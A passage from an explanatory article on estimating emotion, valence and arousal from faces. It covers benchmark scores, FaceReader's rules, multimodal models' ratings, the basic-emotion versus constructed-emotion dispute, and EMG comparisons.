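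Scores were lower on the test videos than on the validation videos. The winning system's score fell from .658 to .62, and its face-only version's from .619 to .54. Liang and colleagues' system from the 2025 contest scored .484 on the best of six selections of validation videos and .458 on the test. Such drops are normal because developers choose the settings that work best on the validation videos, and some of those settings suit only those videos.

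The ranking is probably less precise than it looks. Yu, Wang and colleagues, who won the eighth contest, tested their system on six different selections of validation videos (*Interactive Multimodal Fusion with Temporal Modeling*, 2025). With the same method, arousal scores stayed between .62 and .67, but valence scores ranged from .37 to .60. Kim and Riggan trained their fusion network ten times with different random starting points, and the mean score varied by up to .1 in either direction. All the teams in the 2026 contest were tested on the same 162 videos, which makes the comparison fairer, but the difference of .01 between third and fourth place could easily be due to chance. The gap between the leaders and the baseline is far too large to be explained that way.

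### Rules instead of training on valence and arousal

Software can also calculate valence and arousal with fixed formulas. The best-known example is FaceReader, which the Dutch company Noldus launched in 2007 and sells mainly to researchers. Of the three commercial tools that Wu and colleagues compared, only FaceReader outputs valence and arousal.

FaceReader first estimates the intensity of several expressions, each from 0 to 1, and the activity of 20 action units. According to the manual page for Noldus' *FaceReader 10*, it then applies two rules:

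valence = happy − the largest of (sad, angry, scared, disgusted)

arousal = the mean of the three highest action-unit values

Noldus' *FaceReader methodology note* gives the same rules. The note and the manual both leave out surprise, because it can be pleasant or unpleasant, and the manual also leaves out contempt. FaceReader scores valence from −1 to +1 but arousal only from 0 to +1, so an arousal score of 0 means an inactive face, while a rater's 0 means a neutral level of activation.

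For the shop assistant who smiled at a rude customer, the program might find intensities of 0.6 for happy, 0.2 for angry, 0.1 for sad, 0.05 for disgusted and 0 for scared. The valence rule then gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If sadness doubled to 0.2, valence would not change, because only the strongest negative expression counts.

For arousal, suppose the highest action-unit values are 0.7 for the raised lip corners (action unit 12), 0.3 for the lowered brows (4) and 0.2 for the raised cheeks (6). Their mean is 0.4. But the list also includes the inverse of action unit 43 (closed eyes), because closed eyes indicate low arousal. The manual does not define the inverse. If it is 1 minus the value, her open eyes count as 1, and arousal is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.67. Even a motionless face with open eyes would then have an arousal of 0.33.

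Such rules need no valence or arousal labels, and a user can check them by hand, but they build in assumptions that a trained system could correct. A face that shows only surprise gets a valence of 0, whether the person has won a prize or dropped a plate. Happiness is the only positive expression, so relief or tenderness counts as pleasant only if the program classifies it as happiness. Parting the lips and dropping the jaw both raise the arousal score, so talking probably does too. Because a broad smile and a fierce scowl both involve strong movement, the two formulas tend to produce a V-shaped relation between valence and arousal, whatever the people in the videos feel.

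The accuracy of the valence and arousal values also depends on how well the software detects expressions and facial movements. In a test of FaceReader 7 with posed photographs, Rösch and Schultheiss found that it classified 80% of the emotional expressions correctly and that its action-unit values were moderately valid. The program has more difficulty with less practised posers. Holzmann (2026), in *The accuracy of FaceReader in detecting human emotions from facial expressions*, asked 108 volunteers to imitate, express, exaggerate or suppress emotions. The program recognised happiness in up to 65% of cases, but sadness in at most 7% and fear in at most 3%. Some volunteers may have been bad at looking sad or frightened. Either way, the valence formula subtracts only the negative emotions the program detects, so an undetected sad face is scored as neutral or, with a trace of a smile, as slightly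 pleasant.

Noldus offers a calibration in FaceReader for people whose resting faces look angry. If a person's most neutral image has an anger score of 0.3, the program counts only values above 0.3 as anger. According to Noldus, FaceReader does not distinguish between acted and felt expressions, and it classifies a face as happy if people see it as happy. The network that produces the intensity scores learned from more than 100,000 images that people had labelled, so the scores also depend on observers' judgements.

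In *SeetaPsych v1.0*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. Their free toolkit also computes valence and arousal from expressions and action units, but it learns the formula from AffectNet's labels. They argue that this is easier than learning valence and arousal from the whole image, because the expression gives the rough position on the plane and the action units refine it. The toolkit reached a CCC of .59 on AffectNet's test images, compared with .57 and .60 for its two closest rivals, and took 4.6 milliseconds per image.

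### What general multimodal models can do

A user can also ask a general-purpose AI model to rate the valence and arousal of a face without training it on labels for either. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using 3,500 AffectNet photographs, 500 for each of seven emotion categories. GPT-4o named the category more accurately than nine other general-purpose models and a network trained specifically for the task. Where random guessing would get 14% right, GPT-4o averaged 56% per category when the person's teeth were visible and 45% when they were not, compared with 46% and 39% for the specialised network.

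Tsangko and colleagues note that the photographs may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They examined how GPT-4o arrived at its valence and arousal numbers, but did not compare those numbers with the raters' labels. They had also asked it to describe each face, for example whether the eyebrows were raised and the lips parted. A linear formula based on these descriptions accounted for 72% of the variance in its valence numbers and 77% in its arousal numbers. In the formula, raised eyebrows added 0.64 to valence, forehead wrinkles subtracted 0.39 from valence, and wide-open eyes added 0.25 to arousal.

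These regularities resemble FaceReader's rules, except that nobody wrote them down, and they could go wrong in similar ways. For example, frightened people also raise their eyebrows. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because GPT-4o gave the descriptions and the numbers in the same answer, so the analysis measures how consistent it was with itself. The request also contained a sample answer about a happy face with raised eyebrows and a valence of 0.85, which may have encouraged the link.

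A simple classifier given only valence and arousal recovered GPT-4o's choice of emotion category 78% of the time. It did very well on happy and neutral faces, poorly on angry ones, and never identified disgust correctly. The circumplex predicts roughly this pattern, because unpleasant, activated emotions lie close together on it.

*E³mo-Bench* (2026), which tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, separates the emotion people express in a picture or video from the emotion it evokes in viewers. Emotion-Qwen, a model adapted to emotion tasks, scored 0.66 and 0.62 on the benchmark's two measures for expressed valence, but 0.43 on both for expressed arousal. The arousal of a face on a screen thus seems hard for such a model to judge, although systems trained on Aff-Wild2 usually estimate arousal better than valence.

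General models also have the drawback of failing to process some images. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares models' estimates with viewers' ratings of emotional pictures. In one standard collection, GPT-4.1 failed to process 34 pictures and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 58. If the blocked pictures are mostly the disturbing ones, the scores leave out the most unpleasant part of the collection.

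For video, vision-language models may currently work best as one component among several. Ryumina and colleagues found no earlier contest entry in the work they reviewed that used one to estimate valence and arousal. In their own system, the vision-language model scored .539 by itself, even with a trained network on top, compared with .619 for the specialised face branch. Adding it to face and voice raised the test score from .58 to .61.

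### What a high CCC establishes

Rearranging the CCC formula gives the size of a system's errors:

average squared error = (1 − CCC) × (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²)

If a system's predictions have the same mean and spread as the labels, a CCC of .62, the winning score in 2026, corresponds to an average squared error of 2 × (1 − .62) = 0.76 of the labels' variance. The system therefore typically misses by 0.87 of a standard deviation, compared with one standard deviation for giving every frame the average label. Single readings are therefore rough, and averages over many frames or people are safer, provided that the errors do not all go in the same direction.

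Even an ideal system could not reach 1, because average ratings still contain error, as *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out for ratings of speakers' arousal. For Aff-Wild2 the ceiling is about .93 for both dimensions, the square root of the average rating's estimated reliability (.87 and .86), so most of the gap between .62 and 1 is the systems' own error. AffectNet's ceiling is lower, about .91 for valence and .75 for arousal, so .59 on its images is a better result than it seems.

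The CCC also measures different abilities depending on which frames go into the calculation. For example, one video might show a cheerful person whose valence labels vary around +0.5, and another a gloomy person whose labels vary around −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a system outputs a constant +0.5 for the first video and −0.5 for the second, its CCC is 0.98 over all the frames together but 0 within each video, because its output never changes within a video. A user who wants to detect when a driver's mood worsens needs the score within videos.

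In such a case the system might rely on people's appearance instead of their expressions. Kim and Riggan found that the features their networks had learned for valence and arousal also help to identify people. Adding these features to ArcFace, a face-recognition system, reduced its error rate slightly, from 2.2% to 2.1% on film clips of 67 actors and from 10.6% to 10.4% on YouTube videos of 1,595 people. They did not test whether a person's identity influences the valence and arousal estimates, but a network could use the identity information in these features.

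Kollias and colleagues put each person in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a high score on the test videos means that a system can handle new faces. The same small group of raters labelled all three sets, so the score does not measure how well a system would agree with new raters. If the raters mistook every polite smile for pleasure, the error would be in both the training and test labels, and a system that copied it would score higher than one that avoided it. A high CCC shows that a system agrees with these raters, but checking whether they were right requires evidence from the people in the videos.

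## The dispute over inferring felt emotion from facial expression

Software that labels a scowling driver "angry" relies on an argument, whether or not its developers have spelled it out. The conclusion follows only if three premises hold for anger and scowls, and likewise for any other emotion the software names:

- **Reliability.** People who feel the emotion usually make the expression.
- **Specificity.** People rarely make the expression when they do not feel the emotion.
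- **Generalisability.** Both of these hold across people and situations.

Barrett and colleagues organised their 2019 review around these criteria. They list a fourth, validity, which requires evidence, preferably independent of anyone's judgement, that the person really was in the emotional state. Researchers have almost never tested for that, so the dispute has been about the other three, and mostly about the six emotion categories that have been studied by far the most (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). How well a face reveals valence or arousal is a separate question with its own evidence.

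### Three accounts of what a face expresses

In 1872 Charles Darwin paired particular facial movements with particular emotions, inspired by Duchenne's photographs and the anatomist Charles Bell's drawings. Paul Ekman, who co-created FACS, turned this idea into a research programme. He and his successors developed basic emotion theory, which holds that emotions such as anger and fear are distinct biological states, each with a typical expression that evolved because it was useful. For example, widening the eyes in fear may help a person see more, and wrinkling the nose in disgust may keep them from inhaling something harmful.

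Researchers have proposed slightly different expressions over the years. One common set, which uses FACS action units, is as follows:

| Emotion | Action units | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | Raised upper lip |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 (or 5, 20) | Raised brows and upper lids (or raised upper lids and stretched lips) |
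| Happiness | 6, 12 | Raised cheeks and lip corners |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17 | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners down, with a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Raised brows and upper lids, dropped jaw |

The surprised face includes every movement in the first version of the frightened face, so the two are hard to tell apart even from their written descriptions.

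Basic emotion theorists do not claim that angry people always scowl. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no specific set of muscle actions corresponds one-to-one with "any and every experience of emotion". In their view, each emotion has a family of expressions centred on a typical one, and members of the family may lack one movement or add another. Theorists usually attribute larger departures, such as an angry smile, to something that modifies the expression, for instance a display rule, an effort to hide the feeling or a local "dialect" of expression.

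According to Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, emotions have no typical facial expressions. On this view, the brain uses past experience to construct each emotional episode to suit the situation, and "anger" names a large and varied population of such episodes. An angry person trying to get past an obstacle may scowl, but a smile, a laugh or a stoic stare may work better, and each would be a genuine expression of anger.

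Both sides agree that context matters, but according to Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* (2022), they disagree about whether facial movements have inherent meaning. For a basic emotion theorist, a wrinkled nose inherently means disgust, though context can adjust that meaning, so that above a pair of clenched fists it may express anger. Barrett thinks the meaning of the wrinkled nose comes entirely from its relation to the fists, the setting and whatever else is going on.

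The psychologist Alan Fridlund proposes a third account, the behavioural ecology view, in which facial displays are signals to other people about what someone intends or wants. A scowl warns somebody to back off, and a smile invites friendly contact. Neither has to match a feeling, and their use depends heavily on who is there to see them. In an experiment that Fridlund published in 1991, people watched a pleasant video while electrodes recorded the activity of their smiling muscles. They smiled more when a friend was watching with them, or when they believed that a friend was watching the same video in another room, but they did not report feeling any happier.

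People also smile when they are alone, which seems to count against this view. Fridlund replies that they have an audience in mind. This reply risks making the theory impossible to refute, because one could suppose an imagined audience behind any solitary smile. However, the experiment shows that a researcher can vary the imagined audience and measure what happens.

Athletes provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues describe Olympic medallists who smiled on the podium when they faced the crowd, but not while they waited behind the podium or turned towards a flag, when they were presumably just as happy. Two studies of winning judo fighters looked for Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks along with the lip corners and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners made one in the first study, all during a social interaction, and 25 of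 119 did in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Basic emotion theorists reasonably reply that a person who has just finished a fight may be exhausted, relieved and in pain as well as happy. Other field studies, including Matsumoto and Willingham's 2006 study of athletes, did find the expected expressions. Barrett and colleagues object that such findings generally fail to replicate.

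### How often people make the expected face

In a typical study, researchers try to evoke a certain emotion by showing people a film clip or photograph, or by describing an event. They usually ask the participants what they felt, and coders record how the participants' faces moved. Barrett and colleagues grade the results with cut-offs from earlier reviews. The evidence for reliability is strong if people make the expected expression 70% to 90% of the time, moderate at 40% to 69%, and weak at 20% to 39%. Anything lower does not support the premise.

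Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the results of such studies in three meta-analyses, each of which covers the six emotions:

| What they pooled | Average |
|---|---|
| How often the full expression occurred with the emotion (FACS coding only) | .13 |
| How often the full or a partial expression occurred (any coding system) | .23 |
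| Correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression | .30 |

On average, people made the complete expected face about 13% of the time, too rarely to support the premise. Including partial expressions raises the figure to 23%, just inside the weak range. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and results varied between samples. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The 2019 review had relied on an earlier version of this work, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants and found similar averages. In that version, the frequency for individual emotions ranged from .11 to .35, and the correlation from .06 to .45.

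Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They estimated that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology and stronger than about three-quarters of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. Dismissing it as negligible would mean dismissing most of the field's other findings too.

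They also argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols made choices that shrank the association. The main analyses left out studies that compared the same person's face at different moments, and the figures for happiness left out studies of amusement.

Whether researchers calculate correlations within each person or pool observations across people could matter a good deal. Suppose Anna's smile grows from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale as her happiness rises from 5 to 7, while Ben, who has a less mobile face, goes from 1 to 3 with the same change in happiness. Each smiles more when happier, so the correlation within each person is a perfect 1. If a researcher pools the four observations, the correlation is only .37, because most of the variation in smiling comes from the difference between Anna and Ben.

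The relevant correlation depends on the use. A shop camera that films a customer for the first time has no record of that customer's normal range of expression, so the lower figure is closer to what it can achieve. A system that has recorded the same driver for months could take advantage of the higher correlation.

Measurement error also weakens the association. If self-reports of emotion had a reliability of .70 and the coding of faces .80, a measured correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .40 (.30 divided by the square root of .70 × .80). Weak stimuli may also lower the correlation, since a two-minute film clip may not make anybody very angry, and mild anger may not show. Basic emotion theorists can therefore fairly say that .30 is a low estimate.

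The two papers disagree mainly about what to compare the correlation of .30 with. A correlation that size is good evidence that emotions and faces are connected, which is the claim Witkower, Rule and Tracy set out to defend, but it helps little in working out what one person feels. If anger and scowling both follow bell curves, someone who is angrier than average has a 60% chance of scowling more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Estimating a stranger's anger from their scowl would reduce the typical error by about 5%, compared with assuming that everyone's anger is average.

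A post on an internet forum, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, points out that correlations between facial expression and felt emotion that fall between 0 and 1 refute both the view that the two are unrelated and the view that they match perfectly. It proposes a compromise in which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce some innate behaviours while the cortex learns emotion concepts. Few researchers hold either extreme view, though, so the open questions are how strong the link is and where the variation comes from.

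People make the expected faces much more consistently when researchers ask them to pose emotions. Barrett and colleagues compare two such studies, one with students in Canada and Gabon and one with students in five countries. Participants posed the faces they believed they made when angry, afraid and so on. Support for the expected expressions was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise, weak to moderate for happiness, and weak for disgust and sadness.

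When emotions are ranked by how often people make the expected face, the order for posed expressions is almost the reverse of the order for spontaneous ones. People readily make the expected face when they pose surprise, but hardly ever when they are surprised. With disgust, they make it less readily when posing and more often when they feel the emotion. Posed faces show what people believe about expressions, and those beliefs may come partly from cartoons, films and emoji. A program that recognises posed surprise may therefore have few genuine cases to recognise.

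Display rules are the usual explanation when adults fail to make the expected face, but babies do not follow them. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds, assuming this would make them angry. The infants made movements from the angry face 24% of the time, but 54% of them made movements from the surprised face, 25% from the joyful, 19% from the fearful and 18% from the sad. An infant could make movements from more than one face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made movements from the fearful face and 37% from the joyful one.

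These results are hard to reconcile with basic emotion theory, but they have weaknesses. Infants can't report what they feel, and some may have found the stranger funny. The "surprise" expressions may also be partly mechanical, because infants' eyebrows rise when they open their mouths.

An emotion may also be obvious without showing in the face. Camera crews filmed families at home for four days, and coders identified situations in which children were likely to be angry, such as when they squabbled with siblings or a parent refused them something. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations and whined in about 21%, but scowled in only 16%. The researchers suggested that children use whatever gets results, and that a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

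### How often the same face occurs without the emotion

Most studies of facial expression do not report how often people make the expected face when they do *not* feel the matching emotion. This is a serious gap, because inferring an emotion from a face depends heavily on that rate.

There are many cases of people making a facial expression without the emotion usually associated with it. People scowl in concentration or confusion as well as in anger. They can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose. Newborns raise their cheeks as if smiling during sleep. The psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a gift, then gave them a beautifully wrapped package containing something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, though their slumped shoulders and remarks about the gift suggested that they were not pleased. However,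 these cases do not establish how often such mismatches occur, and the premise is about frequency.

A calculation with an assumed rate shows what is at stake. In Western studies, angry people scowl about 35% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a recent article by Barrett and colleagues. Suppose that people also scowl in 10% of the moments when they are not angry, and that they are angry 5% of the time. Out of 2,000 moments:

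- They are angry in 100, and scowl in 35 of these.
- They are not angry in 1,900, and scowl in 190 of these.

They scowl 225 times in total, and in 35 of those moments they are angry. A scowl therefore means anger in 35 out of 225 cases, or about 16%. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

*p*(anger | scowl) = *p*(scowl | anger) × *p*(anger) / *p*(scowl)

A scowl does carry information about anger, raising its probability from 5% to 16%, while the absence of a scowl lowers it to about 4%. But if software reported anger at every scowl, five out of six of those reports would be wrong. It would be right in 87% of all moments, less often than a program that always answered "not angry", which would be right in 95%.

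Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Share of moments with anger | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| 35% | 1% | 5% | 65% |
| 35% | 10% | 50% | 78% |

Perfect reliability would only double the figure, because most scowls would still come from people who were not angry. Reducing false scowls to 1% would quadruple it. The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half the film clips are meant to provoke anger. Software that performs well in that test could perform very badly on a motorway, even if the link between anger and scowling were the same, because most drivers are not angry most of the time.

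A developer could have the software report anger only when it detects the complete angry face, with tightened lids and lips as well as lowered brows. If people were angry 5% of the time, and made this face in 13% of angry moments and 0.5% of others, someone making it would be angry 58% of the time, but the software would miss 87% of angry moments. Basic emotion theorists may well be right that the full pattern is much more specific to anger than a scowl is, but they would need false-positive rates from ordinary life to show it.

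People who judge faces by eye have the same problem. InternetUA cites the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze showed guilt. He needed to ask how often innocent people in her position would also look down. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped to halt the execution in 2022, but an appeals court refused to overturn the verdict in 2026.

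### Whether the link holds across people and situations

If scowling and anger went together only among American students watching film clips, the inference would be sound only for them. Barrett and colleagues therefore graded the evidence separately for different groups. Their verdicts for people in industrialised societies, and for two groups that bear on whether expressions are innate, were:

| Who, and what kind of expression | Reliability | Specificity |
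|---|---|---|
| Adults, spontaneous, in the laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults, spontaneous, in natural settings | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Newborns, infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

Barrett and colleagues found no systematic studies of spontaneous facial expressions in small, remote societies.

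Studies of people blind from birth support both sides. Basic emotion theorists reason that someone who has never seen a face cannot have copied its expressions, and in 13 studies published between 1980 and 2015, blind participants generally moved their faces in much the same ways as sighted people during emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues object that blind people can learn about expressions from conversation, books and direct instruction. That seems a strained explanation for spontaneous movements, and the similarity suggests that some of these have an innate basis. But neither blind nor sighted people often made the six expected faces, or made them specifically for the matching emotion, so expressions can be partly innate and still be a poor guide to what somebody feels.

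Blind people were also worse than sighted people at posing the expected facial expressions on request. This fits the idea that people learn the standard poses partly by seeing how others portray emotions.

The situation can completely change the meaning of a face. Barrett's best-known example is a close-up photograph of a woman with her eyes squeezed shut and her mouth wide open, apparently screaming in terror. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A basic emotion theorist can accept this example, since the boundaries between typical expressions are blurred and intense joy may sometimes look like fear. It is a bigger problem for software that analyses a cropped face, which has to classify the expression without information about the setting.

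### Why agreement between observers has not settled it

Much of the evidence for basic emotion theory comes from studies in which people look at photographs of posed faces and name the emotion. A 2002 meta-analysis found that people in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people in cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. Proponents of the theory argue that if people everywhere recognise an expression, people everywhere must produce it, since there would otherwise be nothing to recognise. They conclude that an expression produced everywhere must be innate.

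Barrett disputes the first step. In 95% of the studies in that meta-analysis, participants had to choose from a short list, such as the six emotion words. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled cannot say so, and will probably settle for "anger". Participants who were told a story about a determined or puzzled person, instead of an angry one, readily applied that description to the scowling face. Barrett and colleagues grade agreement as moderate to strong when people choose from a list, but weak to moderate when they use their own words.

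When participants choose from a list of emotion words, their answers show that a scowl suggests anger more than it suggests the other five words. If they saw nothing in the faces, they would spread their choices evenly. But their agreement doesn't show that people can recognize felt anger from a scowl, because the people in the pictures were mostly posing. The poses may also be rare in ordinary life. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports that this is the case for infants. People could agree on what a pose means without having seen it in ordinary life, as they agree that a heart shape stands for love without having seen a heart that looks like it.

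Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, argue that evidence alone cannot end the dispute because the two sides make incompatible assumptions. They describe a meta-analysis of about 100 studies, in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled scowls as anger more often than chance. A scientist who treats anger as one natural type will see a universal expression in this result, and will suspect sloppy work when a different method gives a different result. A scientist who treats anger as a varied population will see a regularity that appears under particular conditions, and will want to identify them.

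The two camps tend to talk past each other, but it seems they could agree to count how often people scowl when they report anger and how often they scowl when they don't. They would still disagree about what anger is and whether the reports captured it, but a developer could use the counts to decide whether to sell software that reads anger from faces.

### Whether machine learning can settle it

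Some researchers hoped that computers could use large collections of data to find the true structure of emotion, which psychologists had failed to do. The 2025 review *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* is optimistic about this, as its title indicates. Barrett and colleagues were less hopeful in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to InternetUA, they examined machine-learning studies from both sides of the dispute and found that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples that the researchers had built into them.

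An emotion classifier can seem to confirm the theory used to label its training data. A researcher who believes in six basic emotions collects photographs, asks annotators to give each one of six labels, and trains a classifier that sorts new photographs into the six groups with high accuracy. The classifier could not have found a seventh group, or found that "anger" was really several different things. A second researcher who asks for ratings of valence and arousal gets a system that places every face on a plane, and could equally well conclude that emotion is two-dimensional. *Labels and Emotions*, a historical study, argues that the psychology of expression suited machine learning because both fields worked with facial images and emotion labels.

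Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes a famous 2005 demonstration in which emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for amusement, boredom or the possibility that the sitter was only holding a pose.

The argument is strong against any claim that a classifier has discovered which emotions exist, but weaker against using machine learning to test the link between faces and feelings. A program trained on people's own reports can fail when tested on new people, and how badly it fails is evidence about that link. Simhon and colleagues' program, for instance, had to tell from students' faces which of five kinds of film clip they were watching. The researchers chose the five kinds, but that choice did not determine the program's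 accuracy, which was well above chance but below 50%.

Barrett and colleagues propose that researchers test several theories at once on the same varied data, and include voice, words and context along with the face. For anger, that would mean recording people for long periods in ordinary life, collecting their own reports of what they feel, and comparing a model that detects a typical angry face with one that learns a different pattern for each person and setting. Basic emotion theory predicts that the typical face will account for most of what a face can reveal about anger, while constructed emotion theory predicts that it will account for little. Under Fridlund's theory, either model should improve if it is also given data on who else is in the room.

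## How well felt valence and felt arousal can be read from a face

In the studies of emotion categories, the strength of a feeling and the strength of the expected expression correlated at about .30 on average. Valence should be easier to read because it doesn't require telling apart emotions of the same valence. A program that mistakes anger for disgust and disgust for sadness would still correctly classify the feeling as unpleasant. Action unit 4, which pulls the brows down and together, is part of both the angry and the sad face, so it can be a fair sign of displeasure even if it is a poor sign of anger.

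Arousal has no such advantage. Rage, terror and elation are all highly activated, but no single movement appears in all three of the expected faces for anger, fear and happiness.

### Electrodes over the brow and cheek

Much of the evidence on valence comes from facial electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity through small electrodes on the skin over it. Researchers usually record from the corrugator supercilii, a muscle at the inner end of the eyebrow that produces a frown, and the zygomaticus major, which runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth and produces a smile. The electrodes pick up contractions too slight to see, so EMG can reveal a link between feeling and muscle that a camera would miss.

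Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (*Looking at pictures*, 1993) showed people 21 colour photographs, ranging from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to exciting, for six seconds each. They recorded the activity of two facial muscles, heart rate and skin conductance, and asked people to rate valence and arousal. The facial muscles followed the valence ratings, and skin conductance followed the arousal ratings. A factor analysis of all the measures gave the same division, with one factor combining pleasantness, the facial muscles and heart rate, and the other combining arousal, interest, skin conductance and the time people chose to spend looking at a picture.

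According to the textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, the frowning muscle becomes steadily less active as pictures become more pleasant. The smiling muscle is most active for very pleasant pictures, but it is also more active for very unpleasant pictures than for those in between. In *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity*, Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) tested 68 women and found that valence had a stronger linear effect on the frowning muscle than on the smiling muscle. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* reports the same contrast. Activity over the brow fell as valence rose, whereas activity over the cheek and around the eye followed a V-shape, which was clearer around the eye.

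The brow is a better single gauge of valence than the cheek, because cheek activity can accompany either delight or a grimace. A reading from the cheek alone could suggest that someone looking at a photograph of a wound was mildly pleased.

These relations are much weaker in less heavily averaged data. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition*, participants watched faces change expression and rated their own feelings. Felt valence correlated −.26 with frowning-muscle activity and .28 with smiling-muscle activity, while felt arousal was almost unrelated to either (−.07 and .07). Because activity in the two muscles was nearly uncorrelated (−.05), combining them gives a better estimate of valence. The combined correlation is about .37, only slightly above the .30 for emotion categories, although the two figures come from different kinds of study.

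### Why averages look better than single readings

Many of the high correlations in this field are calculated across pictures rather than people. Researchers average everyone's ratings of each picture, average everyone's muscle activity for the same picture, and correlate the two sets of averages.

Suppose 40 people look at a series of photographs. A person's rating depends partly on the photograph (variance 1) and partly on personal taste (variance 1). The muscle reading also depends partly on the photograph (variance 1), but much more on other things, such as swallowing, a habit of frowning and electrical noise (variance 9). If the only thing the two have in common is the effect of the photograph, the correlation for single readings is:

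1 / √((1 + 1) × (1 + 9)) = 0.22

Averaging over 40 people leaves the effect of the photograph unchanged and divides the rest by 40:

1 / √((1 + 1/40) × (1 + 9/40)) = 0.89

The muscles in this example do not respond to personal taste. Someone who dislikes dogs frowns no more at a puppy than a dog lover does, but the averaged correlation is still 0.89. An average can therefore show clearly that puppies please people more than wounds do, even though a single reading gives little idea of whether a particular person likes a particular puppy.

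Lang and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between skin conductance and arousal across the group than within most individuals. When they ranked each person's pictures from least to most arousing, skin conductance correlated with arousal at .81 across the ranks. Within individuals, 77% of people had a positive correlation, but only 33% had a statistically significant one. With 21 pictures, significance requires a correlation of about .37.

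An advertiser who compares two commercials using 200 viewers needs only the averages, but a car has one driver.

### FaceReader against electrodes and ratings

*Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest comparison of software, electrodes and self-report. It covers version 7 of FaceReader, the commercial program that calculates valence and arousal by fixed rules.

Forty-three student volunteers at the University of Mannheim looked at 60 photographs from a standard collection, each for three seconds. Twenty-four were pleasant (such as animals, babies and erotic scenes), 24 were unpleasant (such as mutilations, attacks and grief), and 12 were neutral (such as household objects). Electrodes over the brow and cheek measured activity in the frowning and smiling muscles, electrodes on the palm measured skin conductance, and a webcam filmed the face. The researchers subtracted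 activity in the frowning muscle from activity in the smiling muscle to get a single EMG measure of valence. They compared every measure with its level in the second before the picture appeared. The volunteers then saw the photographs again and rated how each made them feel, from 1 to 9 for valence and for arousal.

The results for valence were as follows:

| | FaceReader valence | EMG (smiling minus frowning) |
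|---|---|---|
| Difference between pleasant and neutral pictures (*d*) | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Difference between neutral and unpleasant pictures (*d*) | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with valence ratings, all 60 pictures | .63 | .78 |
| Correlation within the 24 pleasant pictures | .51 | .41 |
| Correlation within the 24 unpleasant pictures | −.07 | .58 |

The effect size *d* compares the average difference between two kinds of picture with how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.54 means that about 71% of people had a higher score for the pleasant pictures than for the neutral ones. For neutral against unpleasant pictures, the software's *d* of 0.14 means that about 56% of people had scores in the expected order, close to the 50% expected by chance. These percentages are based on each person's average over a group of pictures and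 would be lower for a single picture.

The software therefore detected pleasure about as well as the electrodes did, but could not reliably distinguish displeasure from indifference. This weakness is not apparent from its correlation of .63 for all the pictures, because a program that responds only to pleasant pictures can still score them above the rest.

Höfling and colleagues considered two explanations. The software might have wrongly scored reactions to neutral pictures as too unpleasant, or it might not be sensitive enough to unpleasant reactions. They preferred the second, since people tend to look slightly displeased by neutral pictures from this collection anyway. They also suspected that spontaneous displeasure rarely looks like the standard angry, sad, disgusted or frightened faces that the software is designed to detect.

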